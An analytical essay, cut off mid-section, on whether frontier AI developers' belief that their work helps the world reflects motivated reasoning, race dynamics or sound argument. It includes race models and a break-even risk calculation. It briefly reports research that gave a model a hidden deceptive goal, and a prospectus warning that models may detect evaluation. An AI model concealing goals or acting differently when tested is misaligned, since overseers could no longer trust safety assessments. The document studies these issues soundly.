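# Competitive Pressure and Motivated Reasoning in Frontier AI Laboratories: Why Developers May Believe Their Work Is Net Beneficial

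## The belief and the possible explanations for it

Frontier developers are companies that train artificial intelligence models at or near the highest capability reached so far. The main ones are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google DeepMind, Elon Musk's xAI, and Meta. Several of their founders and leaders have said publicly that the technology could cause human extinction. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that ranked the "risk of extinction from AI" with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* lists among its signatories the chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and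 Dario Amodei of Anthropic, along with two co-founders of xAI. Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Meta, did not sign, according to IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in risk of extinction* (2023).

The signatories' companies kept building AI, and their leaders describe the work as good for the world. In a passage Lawfare reproduces, Anthropic calls its position "a calculated bet" and argues that if powerful AI is "coming regardless", the world is better off with safety-minded developers at the frontier than without them. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that refusing to build would deprive humanity of the benefits or leave AI to authoritarian powers, and that building too fast would be reckless.

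A person can consistently think that AI is very dangerous and that it is somewhat less dangerous with their own company in the field. The belief still needs explaining, because it gives its holders a reason to continue work they were already doing, which pays extremely well.

### What the holders of the belief have at stake

Anthropic went public in November 2026. It raised $81.3 billion, the largest stock-market debut on record, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion including stock options and restricted stock, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO*. Each of its seven founders kept a stake worth more than $17 billion at the price range announced beforehand, by the calculation in ABC News' *What to know before Anthropic goes public* (2026). The Week's *Anthropic*, a digest of press commentary, reports that nearly all of the company's 5,300 employees are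 now millionaires.

OpenAI hopes to go public in 2027. Its latest financing valued it at $1.25 trillion, but its annualized revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) was $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below its internal outlook for the quarter, according to *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times. Anthropic's figure a month earlier was $81 billion. The comparison somewhat overstates Anthropic's lead, because Anthropic books the full value of certain sales through cloud providers while OpenAI books only its own share, as Financial Express' *Anthropic vs OpenAI* (2026) explains. SpaceX, which owns xAI according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), raised $75 billion when it went public in June.

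These companies would also find it hard to stop growing. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, and OpenAI has committed to around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. A chief executive who came to think the work did more harm than good would have to explain this to investors and to employees who own shares. None of this makes the belief false, because Anthropic's founders are equally rich whether or not the company lowers the risk from AI.

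In race dynamics, rivals' speed gives each developer more incentive to go faster and spend less on safety. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes how this happens. When one company cuts spending on safety, security and impact evaluation to move faster, its expected place in the race improves and everyone else's gets worse, which gives the others a reason to make the same cut. Each company responds sensibly to its own situation, but all of them end up with less safety than they would have chosen together. In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), participants chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that liability, coordination and customers' demand for reliable products can all change these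 incentives.

Race dynamics make the belief harder to assess, because the same fact supports it and gives people a motive to hold it. If rivals will keep developing AI whatever one company does, that company has an honest argument for staying in the race, but also a strong wish for the argument to be sound.

### What "net beneficial" means

A company is net beneficial if the world is better off than it would have been had the company not existed, or not done the work in question. Writing $W$ for how well things go for the world, the claim is that

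$$E[W \mid \text{the company does the work}] > E[W \mid \text{the company does not}]$$

where $E$ stands for an expected value, an average over the possible outcomes weighted by their probability. The right-hand side is a counterfactual. It depends on what everyone else would have done, and nobody ever gets to observe it.

Some invented numbers illustrate how much the result depends on that term. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10% with a certain careful company at the frontier, but would be 12% without it because a careless rival would have taken its customers and researchers. On this measure the company does good, even though its industry still runs a 10% risk of catastrophe. Now suppose instead that the company's success drew in money and spurred its rivals, and that the chance would have been 8% without the company. Then the company does harm, even if it was just as careful.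 Its staff would see the same safety tests and the same conscientious colleagues in both cases.

The comparison also depends on the alternative considered. Founding a laboratory in 2021, continuing to run it in 2026 and training its next model are separate decisions, so a company could have improved the world by existing and still make it worse with its next model. "Better than if we were absent" is also a fairly low bar, because the same people and money might have done more good elsewhere.

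In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei recalls the "haunting question" of whether to work in AI at all. He answers that the odds of disaster are not fixed, because they depend on how developers train, test and hold back their models. This is surely right, but it shows only that a developer's choices matter. It doesn't establish whether a particular developer's presence lowers the odds of disaster after counting its effect on its rivals.

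### Motivated reasoning and its neighbours

Motivated reasoning is reasoning in which wanting to reach a conclusion affects how a person looks for and weighs evidence, usually without the person noticing. It differs from lying because the person believes the conclusion. Honest mistakes are also sincere, but they are as likely to go against a person's interests as to favor them, and they tend to go away when someone supplies the missing fact. Reasonable disagreement arises when the evidence is thin enough that careful people can start from different assumptions and continue to disagree. The counterfactual in the definition of net benefit leaves plenty of room for such disagreement, and also for motivated reasoning, since a convenient estimate of it will never be corrected by observation.

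A single statement will rarely show which of these explanations applies. Evidence of motivated reasoning comes from a pattern, such as repeated errors that favor the profitable conclusion, or much harsher scrutiny of objections than of supporting arguments. Even such a pattern would not show that the belief is false, since a person can badly want a conclusion, reason unfairly towards it and still be right.

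In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a reply to Amodei's September essay, Dave Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei means what he writes, but does not give Altman or Musk the same credit. He nevertheless argues that good intentions are "easily warped in utterly predictable ways". His evidence is that Amodei's proposals all favour Anthropic and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay going public. This is suggestive, but a sincere person whose company really had the best safety practices would also propose that everyone adopt them.

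*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) explicitly names motivated reasoning as a possible reason why so many actors are racing to build autonomous AI systems more capable than people without a strong case that such systems would be safe. Its lead author, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also signed the 2023 statement. The paper's other explanations are the profit motive, national security, a belief that the risks are small beside the benefits, a utopian desire for acceleration and, among some individuals, a willingness to welcome humanity's replacement. It says that motivated reasoning "may also be at play" and that developers may be blind to the risks because of confirmation bias or a desire to see their decisions as right. The interest behind this could be money, a good opinion of oneself or power. For the psychology, the paper cites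 the psychologist Ziva Kunda's 1990 work.

Bengio and his co-authors offer this as a possible factor but present no data on what developers believe or how they came to believe it. Their paper also argues for a different kind of AI, one that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals.

The charge also needs adjusting for the leaders who signed the extinction statement. Bengio and colleagues describe people who do not see the risks, but Altman, Hassabis and Amodei acknowledged them by signing. If wishful thinking is biasing their reasoning, it presumably affects their estimate of how much safer the world is with their own company in the race.

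Other critics put less weight on psychology. *Why They're Worried* (2023) reports interviews with signatories of the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in AI development, and many of them did not demonize the developers. Phillip Isola, a computer scientist at MIT, blamed competition and "incentives toward power" as well as money. Another signatory, Perilli, suspected ambition, and thought that nobody with the chance to be the person who delivers human-level AI would let a group of ethicists stand in the way.

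### Four explanations

The simplest explanation is that the belief is true and its holders have good reasons for it. In that case, the leaders do have interests at stake, but they would believe the same thing without their shares. Amodei offers some support for this explanation when he writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, but says that at other times it does not, and that some of its choices were forced. He adds that Amodei "has to take this position", since only the view that good practice can make the risks acceptable would justify Anthropic's strategy. Anthropic's need for this view is a reason to check it more carefully, but is not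 evidence against it.

A selection effect could produce the same pattern without anyone changing their mind. People who think that building AI carefully will help the world apply for jobs at AI companies, and people who think it reckless mostly do not. Amodei describes something like this in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, saying that many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice the company was known for. By his account, Amodei was already convinced that AI would speed up medical research when he entered the field in 2014. But his belief that Anthropic in particular improves the world cannot predate his stake in the company, which dates from its founding.

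If motivated reasoning explains the belief, developers hold it sincerely, but the same people would hold it less strongly, or not at all, without the same interests. In *Principles for the AGI race*, William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, takes this possibility seriously without claiming to have shown it. He recommends rules of conduct to help people tell whether racing to build a dangerous technology first is the best path or "a hubristic self-delusion", and notes that there were also plausible arguments for joining the Manhattan Project. The motive need not be money. Nitasha Tiku of The Washington Post, quoted in The Week, writes that Anthropic's staff genuinely think they "know what's best for the world", and a former employee told her that many of them therefore consider it responsible for the company to gain more power.

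Finally, the statements may be strategic, made without being fully believed. A comment in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, predicts that competition will push firms to release and promote models even when they understand internally that serious harm is probable. Such a firm would not be deceiving itself. Critics also suspect that the warnings are strategic, and Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of hype and of seeking regulation that suits it. Outlook India found no evidence that he timed his September essay to the share offering. Company leaders also accuse each other of insincerity. According to Tahiti Infos' *Le patron d’Anthropic se défend de vouloir “céder le libre arbitre humain” à l’IA* (2026), Amodei complained in November that certain heads of AI companies, whom he did not name, repeat slogans about human control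 and change nothing in their products.

All four explanations can be true at once, even of one person. Someone might join a laboratory as a sincere optimist because of an argument that was sound at the time, fail to reexamine that argument as the shares gained value, and slightly understate the risks when speaking to investors. The useful question is how much each explanation contributes, and their predictions differ somewhat.

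| | The belief is true and well founded | Selection | Motivated reasoning | Strategic speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private documents | Same view as in public; serious work on the case against; stated conditions for stopping | Same view as in public, often older than the job | Same view as in public, but the reasons change whenever the old ones become inconvenient | A different view from the public one; discussion of how to present it |
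| Costly decisions | The company gives up money or its lead when its own argument requires it | The company acts on the belief, whether right or wrong | Limits loosen when they begin to bind, each time for a reason that seems good | Sacrifices are cheap, or happen only where outsiders can see them |
| Staff surveys | Informed outsiders with no stake come close to the staff's view | Staff are more optimistic than outsiders from their first day | Optimism grows with years of service and size of shareholding | Anonymous answers are gloomier than official statements |
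| People who leave | Most still hold the belief afterwards | Leavers had doubts early, or never fitted in | Views shift once the person's interests do, without new evidence about AI | Leavers report that leaders said other things in private |

Private documents are good evidence of whether developers believe what they say publicly. They do little to distinguish the other explanations, because under each of them people write what they think. Costly decisions have a similar limit. A company that gives up a billion dollars for its principles has shown that it believes in them, but it may still be mistaken about how its presence affects the AI race.

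Surveys could distinguish selection from motivated reasoning, but only if they follow the same people over time. A single survey that found long-serving staff more optimistic than new staff would prove little, because the doubters may have left. No survey of staff would establish whether the belief is true. That requires examining the argument itself and asking people who gain nothing from the answer.

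Testimony from people who have left a lab needs the most care. Many keep their shares, and some move to a rival or to an organisation that campaigns against their old employer, so leaving often replaces one interest with another. Their testimony carries more weight when it goes against their own interests. Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* records that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, later pledged to donate his equity. Such a pledge makes a financial motive for his views less likely, though it does not make them correct.

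## The argument for building at the frontier

The frontier argument is the claim that a careful developer must stay at or near the frontier to reduce the risks of AI. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) is an early statement of it, and Amodei's November 2026 essay is the current one. Taken together, and put as strongly as possible, the case has six premises:

1. Someone will build powerful AI whatever any one company does.
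2. Making such AI safe requires research on the most capable models.
3. A leading company with good safety practices can pull its rivals, and eventually the law, towards them.
4. A company with a lead can spend some of it on caution, for example by delaying a release.
5. Authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.
6. AI will bring enormous benefits in medicine, science and the reduction of poverty, so delay has a cost in lives.

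Together they support the bet Anthropic describes, that if a safety-minded group stays out of frontier development, its place will simply go to people who care less about the dangers.

In 2023 Anthropic gave the need for safety research on frontier systems as a major reason for its existence, whereas in 2026 Amodei relied mostly on influence. He argued that a company that builds carefully can change how the whole industry behaves, and so make the overall risk lower than if the company did not exist. A laboratory slightly behind the leader might also have models capable enough for safety research, but influence grows with a company's market position, so the later argument gives a company a reason to try to lead the market.

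### Whether someone else would build it

Developers know fairly well how to make models better. *Core views* describes scaling laws, which let developers predict how much a model will improve if they make it larger and train it on more data. It adds that training the largest systems still cost far less than a scientific project such as the Hubble Space Telescope, so there was a lot of room for growth. If the method is known and affordable, many organisations will use it. According to Mowshowitz's critical review, *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei concluded in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that others will go ahead regardless. Anthropic used the same reasoning in 2026 when it dropped its promise to stop training if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards. Futurism's *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge* quotes the new policy's argument that if careful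 developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

Karpf rejects the premise. He writes that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation changes which uses of a technology the market rewards. He is right about governments, but a single company can't regulate the market and has to act in it as it is. A company can still affect what governments think is possible, though, and Mowshowitz complains that Amodei's January essay committed Anthropic to racing while ruling out most of the ambitious alternatives.

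The premise looks weaker when applied to the past. According to Anthropic's *Core views*, members of its founding team developed the scaling laws in 2019 and then led the effort to train GPT-3, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. Google researchers had invented the transformer, the type of neural network behind GPT-3, but Google did not fully commit to large language models until ChatGPT's success alarmed its leaders. So for some years nobody else was about to do the same work as quickly. The premise is far more plausible in 2026, when several companies are spending enormous sums on the same methods, but they are doing so partly because of the earlier work by Anthropic's founders.

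The argument also depends on others building powerful AI at about the same time, not just eventually. In his September essay, Amodei writes that an extra year or two of work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend) before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. If so, a company that brings powerful AI forward by a year does a lot of harm, even if a rival would eventually have built it.

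### Whether safety research needs the strongest models

Anthropic gave several reasons why safety research needs large models. Large models differ in kind from small ones, and some of the differences emerge suddenly and are hard to predict. The most serious dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models, including Constitutional AI (a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles) and debate (models argue against each other in front of a judge). If large models turn out to be very dangerous, working on them is also the only way to get convincing evidence of it. Anthropic adds in a footnote that customer access is not enough, because researchers have to retrain the models and study their internal workings.

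Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* describes an experiment of this kind from 2023. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, was working on a version of Claude with the secret goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. He wanted to see whether standard training methods would remove the deception. Someone who could only send questions to Claude could not have run this experiment.

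However, *Core views* also reports that Anthropic's interpretability research had succeeded on small language models. This research tries to turn the computations inside a neural network into algorithms that people can understand, and it had found a mechanism behind much of the small models' ability to learn from examples in a prompt. The company also planned to train dangerous tendencies into models too weak to do harm, and said it would not do this with models capable of serious harm. Outsiders can do similar work on open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain, although these usually trail the best closed ones. The premise therefore holds for only some important questions.

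Amodei's September essay partly supports the premise but also complicates it. He writes that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone significantly. Studying alignment with them would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria, whereas current models are a "gold mine of insight". If he is right, researchers can learn things from strong models that they can't learn from weak ones. But in 2023 Anthropic justified its place at the frontier by the research that the strongest models made possible, and those are the models he now compares to bacteria. The two positions are consistent if the early years were valuable mainly for building a team, methods and a market position for later. That may have been worthwhile, but it is not the justification Anthropic gave in 2023.

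A safety researcher might also study frontier models inside somebody else's company. Anthropic now gives employee-like access to embedded evaluators from outside organisations such as METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the laboratories have not delivered the full access they promised, because they want to protect their intellectual property. He notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted parts of METR's recent findings. These limits slightly strengthen Anthropic's case for building frontier models itself, since they suggest that outsiders will only ever see what the owner allows.

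However, access to the best models does not help a laboratory that has too little time to study them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) compares the capability of the best models with the range of capabilities that researchers know how to make safe. When developers race, researchers have less time to study each generation of models before the next arrives, and competition draws people and AI labour away from safety work.

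Anthropic reported that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. One week is a small sample, and some safety research needs many people but few chips. The share is still low for a company that gave safety research as a major reason for existing, even if it amounts to more computing power than most universities could afford.

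### Whether good practices spread

Anthropic uses the term "race to the top" for competition that pushes developers to copy each other's safety practices. The idea is that one company shows a responsible practice is workable, and its rivals then adopt it because they want the same staff, customers and press coverage. Amodei stresses that the term does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

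His example is hiring. When a candidate accepts a job at Anthropic because of some practice the company is known for, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. After a few candidates have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but argues that a candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic has a reason to name whatever the company is proud of, so rivals may get an exaggerated idea of how much the practice matters to recruits. Amodei's account also comes from only one side, since he hears what the candidates tell him but isn't present when a rival decides to change its policy.

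Published safety policies are firmer evidence. In September 2023 Anthropic became the first company to publish a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks from its models. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks, and says these have served as a foundation for regulation, including in California. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says the company had hoped from the start that others would do the same. It's hard to see how a campaign group without its own model could have shown that an AI company can operate under such rules.

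Counting the companies that have a framework is easier than learning whether the frameworks made any of them more careful. One company's influence can also make others less careful. GovAI hopes that other companies will copy the new risk reports in Anthropic's 2026 revision of its framework, but worries that they will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Amodei's remarks imply that this influence depends a great deal on belonging to the leading group of companies, and less on being first within it. In an October exchange that *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces, he told his critic Nathan Calvin that the race to the top is "hugely more effective" if the company practising it is at the frontier. He wrote in a footnote to his November essay that it still works for a company that is not in the lead, though not quite as powerfully. If so, Anthropic could keep most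 of its influence as a close second while doing less to speed up the field. Calvin also complained that Anthropic had commented that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei conceded that the company could have handled this better, but he has not explained why Anthropic needs to be first.

### What a lead buys, and what it costs

Amodei admits there is "a real tension" because a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". A lead shows rivals what is possible, attracts investors to the industry and gives every competitor a reason to hurry.

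In its early years Anthropic tried to avoid this. According to *Core views*, it generally did not publish research that made models more capable. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It released Claude only after the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed, so Claude did not set the pace. A company whose models are the best available can't wait like this without holding back its main product, and by September 2026 Anthropic was, in Karpf's words, "currently winning that AI race".

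The best evidence that a lead can allow a developer to be cautious comes from 2026. Amodei told Calvin that Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. In the meantime, a limited set of partners used them for defence. Amodei estimates that the delay used up a significant part of a lead of several months. A company level with its rivals would have found it much harder to wait.

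But delaying a release does not necessarily slow development, because the company can keep training models and use the withheld one in its own research. METR's findings, which Mowshowitz discusses in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggest that the speed of development inside the company is now the larger concern. METR estimates that capabilities are advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's contribution to AI research probably accounts for most of the acceleration.

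Even with a lead, the company may also be unable to slow down for long. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the company's prospectus, Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does. By his reading, Anthropic also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds the next generation of AI. In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, players responded to their opponent's last move as well as to their position in the race, so a leader's caution might encourage caution in others while its lead tempts them to cut corners. In the economic model of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), total risk rises in the calibrated cases as laboratories join the race. That result assumes a fixed hazard for each laboratory's frontier, whereas Anthropic claims that its presence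 makes other laboratories safer.

### Whether careful building is safe enough

This argument assumes that a careful developer can build powerful AI safely, which Anthropic did not take for granted in 2023. *Core views* sets out three scenarios. If safety is easy, the company's choices matter less because catastrophic failures are unlikely. If safety is hard but achievable, Anthropic contributes by finding safe methods and spreading them. If making powerful AI safe is essentially impossible, Anthropic's job is to prove this and raise the alarm so that the world stops building it. *Core views* warns that the impossible case might look like the easy one until very powerful systems exist, and that the signs may be sudden and hard to spot.

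A frontier developer does the most good in the middle scenario. In the last one, its value depends on whether it recognizes the situation in time and then acts against its own business. Amodei writes that he believes safe AI is possible and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz objects that the essay doesn't explain why he believes this or how he would find out that he was wrong. The prospectus gives some reason for concern about whether he would find out. It describes models' possible awareness of being under evaluation as "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", according to Hindustan Times.

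### The lead over China

Amodei's first reason in November for rejecting a pause is that authoritarian states must not build AI first. In his September essay, he writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. He fears those projects would take alignment risks that American companies avoid. If they got through these safely, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

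Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but argues that a lead in AI would not automatically bring military domination. One country might have the best model while the other is better at robotics or uses more AI in its factories. Drones require minerals, factories, engineers and supply chains as well as AI. A real danger would require a specific capability, such as launching cyberattacks that the other side can't detect or recover from, which a few months' lead on general tests may not provide.

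He also thinks a very large American lead could be dangerous. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race between the two countries would also shorten the time available to solve the alignment problem and make it much harder for them to cooperate on safety research.

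*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* makes a broader objection, arguing that authoritarianism is an internal characteristic of a country and doesn't make it a threat to others. This is logically correct, but it shows only that the threat needs separate evidence. A government could still reasonably refuse to rely on a rival's restraint for its security.

People who think the threat is real still disagree about how much hurry it calls for. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, believes China is too far behind for a slowdown to endanger the Western lead, and Mowshowitz estimates a larger lead than Amodei does. If they are right, Amodei's own rule leaves a lot of room to slow down. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* points to a tension in asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. It cites a model in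 which greater fear of a catastrophe, rather than a shortage of chips, leads the trailing country to stop sprinting.

Even if the premise is true, it is about countries, and an American lead held by OpenAI or Google would keep China second just as well. The premise therefore gives no reason for Anthropic in particular to exist. To link it to Anthropic, Amodei can point to things that Anthropic does and others do not. In his reply to Calvin, he lists its support for chip export controls and its refusal to sell to companies under Chinese control, which he says no other frontier company has matched and which cost it significant business. These are real contributions if the policies are good, but an argument based on them is much narrower than the claim that a democracy must win.

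### The cost of waiting

Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He has personal reasons for impatience. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he survived an early-stage cancer that nobody could have treated fifty years ago. If his forecast is even roughly right, a year's delay would lead to a great many preventable deaths.

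This is a reason against stopping all AI development. It is a weaker defence of one company if others would build AI anyway, because they would also deliver most of the cures, and nearly as soon. A company that discounts its harms because rivals would have caused them anyway has to discount its benefits for the same reason. It can fairly claim only the benefits that would otherwise have come later, or that would have been lost to a catastrophe its care prevented. Amodei now wants the industry to improve its models more slowly, which implies that he thinks some delay in the benefits is justified.

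### How far the other laboratories agree

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) records that Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon voiced support for Amodei's call to slow down. Outlook India cautions that neither Altman nor Musk fully endorsed the plan. Altman agreed on the need to slow down and promised that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators, while Musk wrote only "Dario is right". These responses suggest that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI accept that excessive speed adds to the risk. Altman's promise is also a small example of a good practice spreading, whatever he thinks of the theory behind it.

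Since at least 2019, OpenAI's leaders have accepted the idea of using a lead over rivals to allow time for caution. Amodei, who then worked there, argued that the company should scale up its language models as fast as possible but not release them immediately, and Altman agreed. There is less agreement on China policy, and Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that OpenAI has stopped supporting export controls. Musk's three words don't show whether he thinks safety research needs frontier models or expects rivals to copy xAI's practices. These accounts name no Meta executive as a supporter. A company whose leaders see little danger of catastrophe doesn't need the frontier argument, because the ordinary case for selling a useful product is enough.

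All five companies act as though their rivals will keep building, but the wish for profit explains this equally well. The more of the argument they share, the less it justifies any one company's work. According to the argument, Anthropic lowers the risk by taking the place of a less careful developer. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind are nearly as careful as Anthropic, its absence would make little difference. If they are much less careful, their leaders' agreement with Amodei adds little support to the argument.

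### A break-even calculation

The disagreements about speed and influence can be combined in a simple calculation. Let $P$ be the probability of an AI catastrophe if the company never enters the field. This already includes everything its rivals would do. If the company enters, its research and example cut the risk by a fraction $r$. Its competition also speeds up the field, which raises the risk by a fraction $a$. But a share $q$ of that acceleration would have happened anyway, so the company is responsible only for $a(1-q)$. The risk with the company in the field is then

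$$P' = P\,\bigl(1 + a(1-q)\bigr)(1 - r)$$

and entry lowers the risk, so that $P' < P$, only if

$$a(1-q) < \frac{r}{1-r}$$

Suppose that the company's influence cuts the risk by 10%. The right-hand side is then $0.1/0.9$, or about 11%, and the largest acceleration effect the company can have while still lowering the risk depends on $q$:

| Share of the acceleration that would have happened anyway ($q$) | Largest $a$ at which entry still lowers the risk |
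|---|---|
| 0 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 22% |
| 0.8 | 56% |
| 0.95 | 222% |

Two people might agree that the risk without the company is 10%, that its influence cuts this by a tenth and that the acceleration raises it by 30%. If one thinks that 80% of the acceleration would have happened anyway, she calculates a risk of about 9.5% with the company. If the other thinks that only half would have, he gets about 10.4%. They reach opposite conclusions about whether the company should exist because they disagree about $q$. On these figures, the company lowers the risk only if $q$ is above about 63%.

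Nobody can observe $q$ directly, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Google's slow start with language models suggests that $q$ was low around 2020. OpenAI and Anthropic both now report that AI is speeding up their research. This suggests that each would have discovered this without the other, and so that $q$ is higher today. A company has a reason to estimate $q$ as high, because a high $q$ makes the acceleration look almost harmless. It has the same reason to overestimate $r$, but outsiders can partly check $r$ by looking at which safety methods and policies others have copied.

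The calculation leaves out the benefits of AI and the question of who controls it. It also treats the quantities as independent, which they probably are not. According to Amodei, leading the field increases both a company's influence and how much it accelerates others, so a larger $r$ tends to come with a larger $a$.

High values of $q$ also fit poorly with high values of $r$. If the field would move at nearly the same speed without Anthropic, it is not obvious why Anthropic should be able to steer it. A defender could answer that speed depends on chips, money and widely known methods, while safety practices are easy to copy. That is a good answer for a published policy or a new testing method, but it is less convincing for practices that would cost a rival revenue to copy, such as holding back a finished model for four months.

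## Models of a race between developers

The break-even calculation took a company's effect on the speed of the field as given, whereas formal models of a race derive it from the developers' choices. The modeller decides what each developer wants and knows, then looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer would gain by changing its own while the others keep to theirs. Competitive pressure enters through the assumed payoffs, so a model can't prove that real laboratories feel it. In an experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, however, people did take more risks when they were behind. A model can show how strong the pressure would have to be to change developers' choices, and what one careful company could do about it.

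### How competition lowers safety

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out an early model that much of the later work builds on. In it, $n$ teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

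A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets $1 - e$, where $e$ stands for enmity. At $e = 0$ it doesn't care who wins, and at $e = 1$ a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. (A team may know its budget and staff perfectly well without knowing how hard the problem is.) If every team picks the same $s$, each wins with probability $1/n$. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by about $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning in place of a rival is worth $se$, so the team gains $\varepsilon se/\mu$. But if it would have won anyway, a disaster is now more likely by $\varepsilon$, which costs it $\varepsilon/n$ on average. The gain and the cost balance when

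$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. An extra team raises the danger because a team pays for its own carelessness only when it wins. With more rivals it wins less often, but cutting corners improves its chances by as much as before.

With $\mu = 2$ and $e = 1$, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
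| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Halving the enmity cuts the 60% to 20%. Information raises the danger because teams can see when a gamble is worthwhile. If teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take risks. If everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety depends on its lead, $\Delta$. The second team can overtake a leader with safety $s$ only by dropping its own safety to $s - \Delta$. It will do so if $s - \Delta$ is more than the $(1-e)s$ it gets by letting the leader win. The leader therefore has to lower its safety to $s = \Delta/e$, which is almost nothing in a close race.

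Extra teams make the race safer in one case, when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. The winner is then less likely to be one of the weak teams that take risks.

Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in an early draft of *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, attribute the harm from information in the original model to two extreme assumptions: the slightest advantage settles the race, and only the winner can cause a disaster. If luck also affects who wins, public knowledge often makes the race safer, because teams that discover they are far apart compete less. If the losers' systems can cause a disaster too, the race becomes more dangerous, because each developer has a reason to rely on the others' caution. This last case seems closer to the situation in 2026, when several companies run models of similar strength.

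### A shared danger and a private prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, focuses on the shared danger. His model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory divides its compute between serving customers, capability research and safety research. Gan fixes the safety share at 5%, so a laboratory decides only how much compute to use for capability research.

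The danger at any moment depends on how capable the models are and how fast they are improving, and it shrinks as safety knowledge builds up. A slower laboratory reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it also spends more months with dangerous models in use. In the baseline case, the benefit of the added knowledge outweighs the longer exposure, so delay reduces risk.

In one model, three laboratories each contribute a third of the danger, and a catastrophe at any one of them destroys the value of all three. They also compete for a commercial prize, and arriving early improves the odds of winning it. A laboratory one year ahead of two tied rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time when all three are tied.

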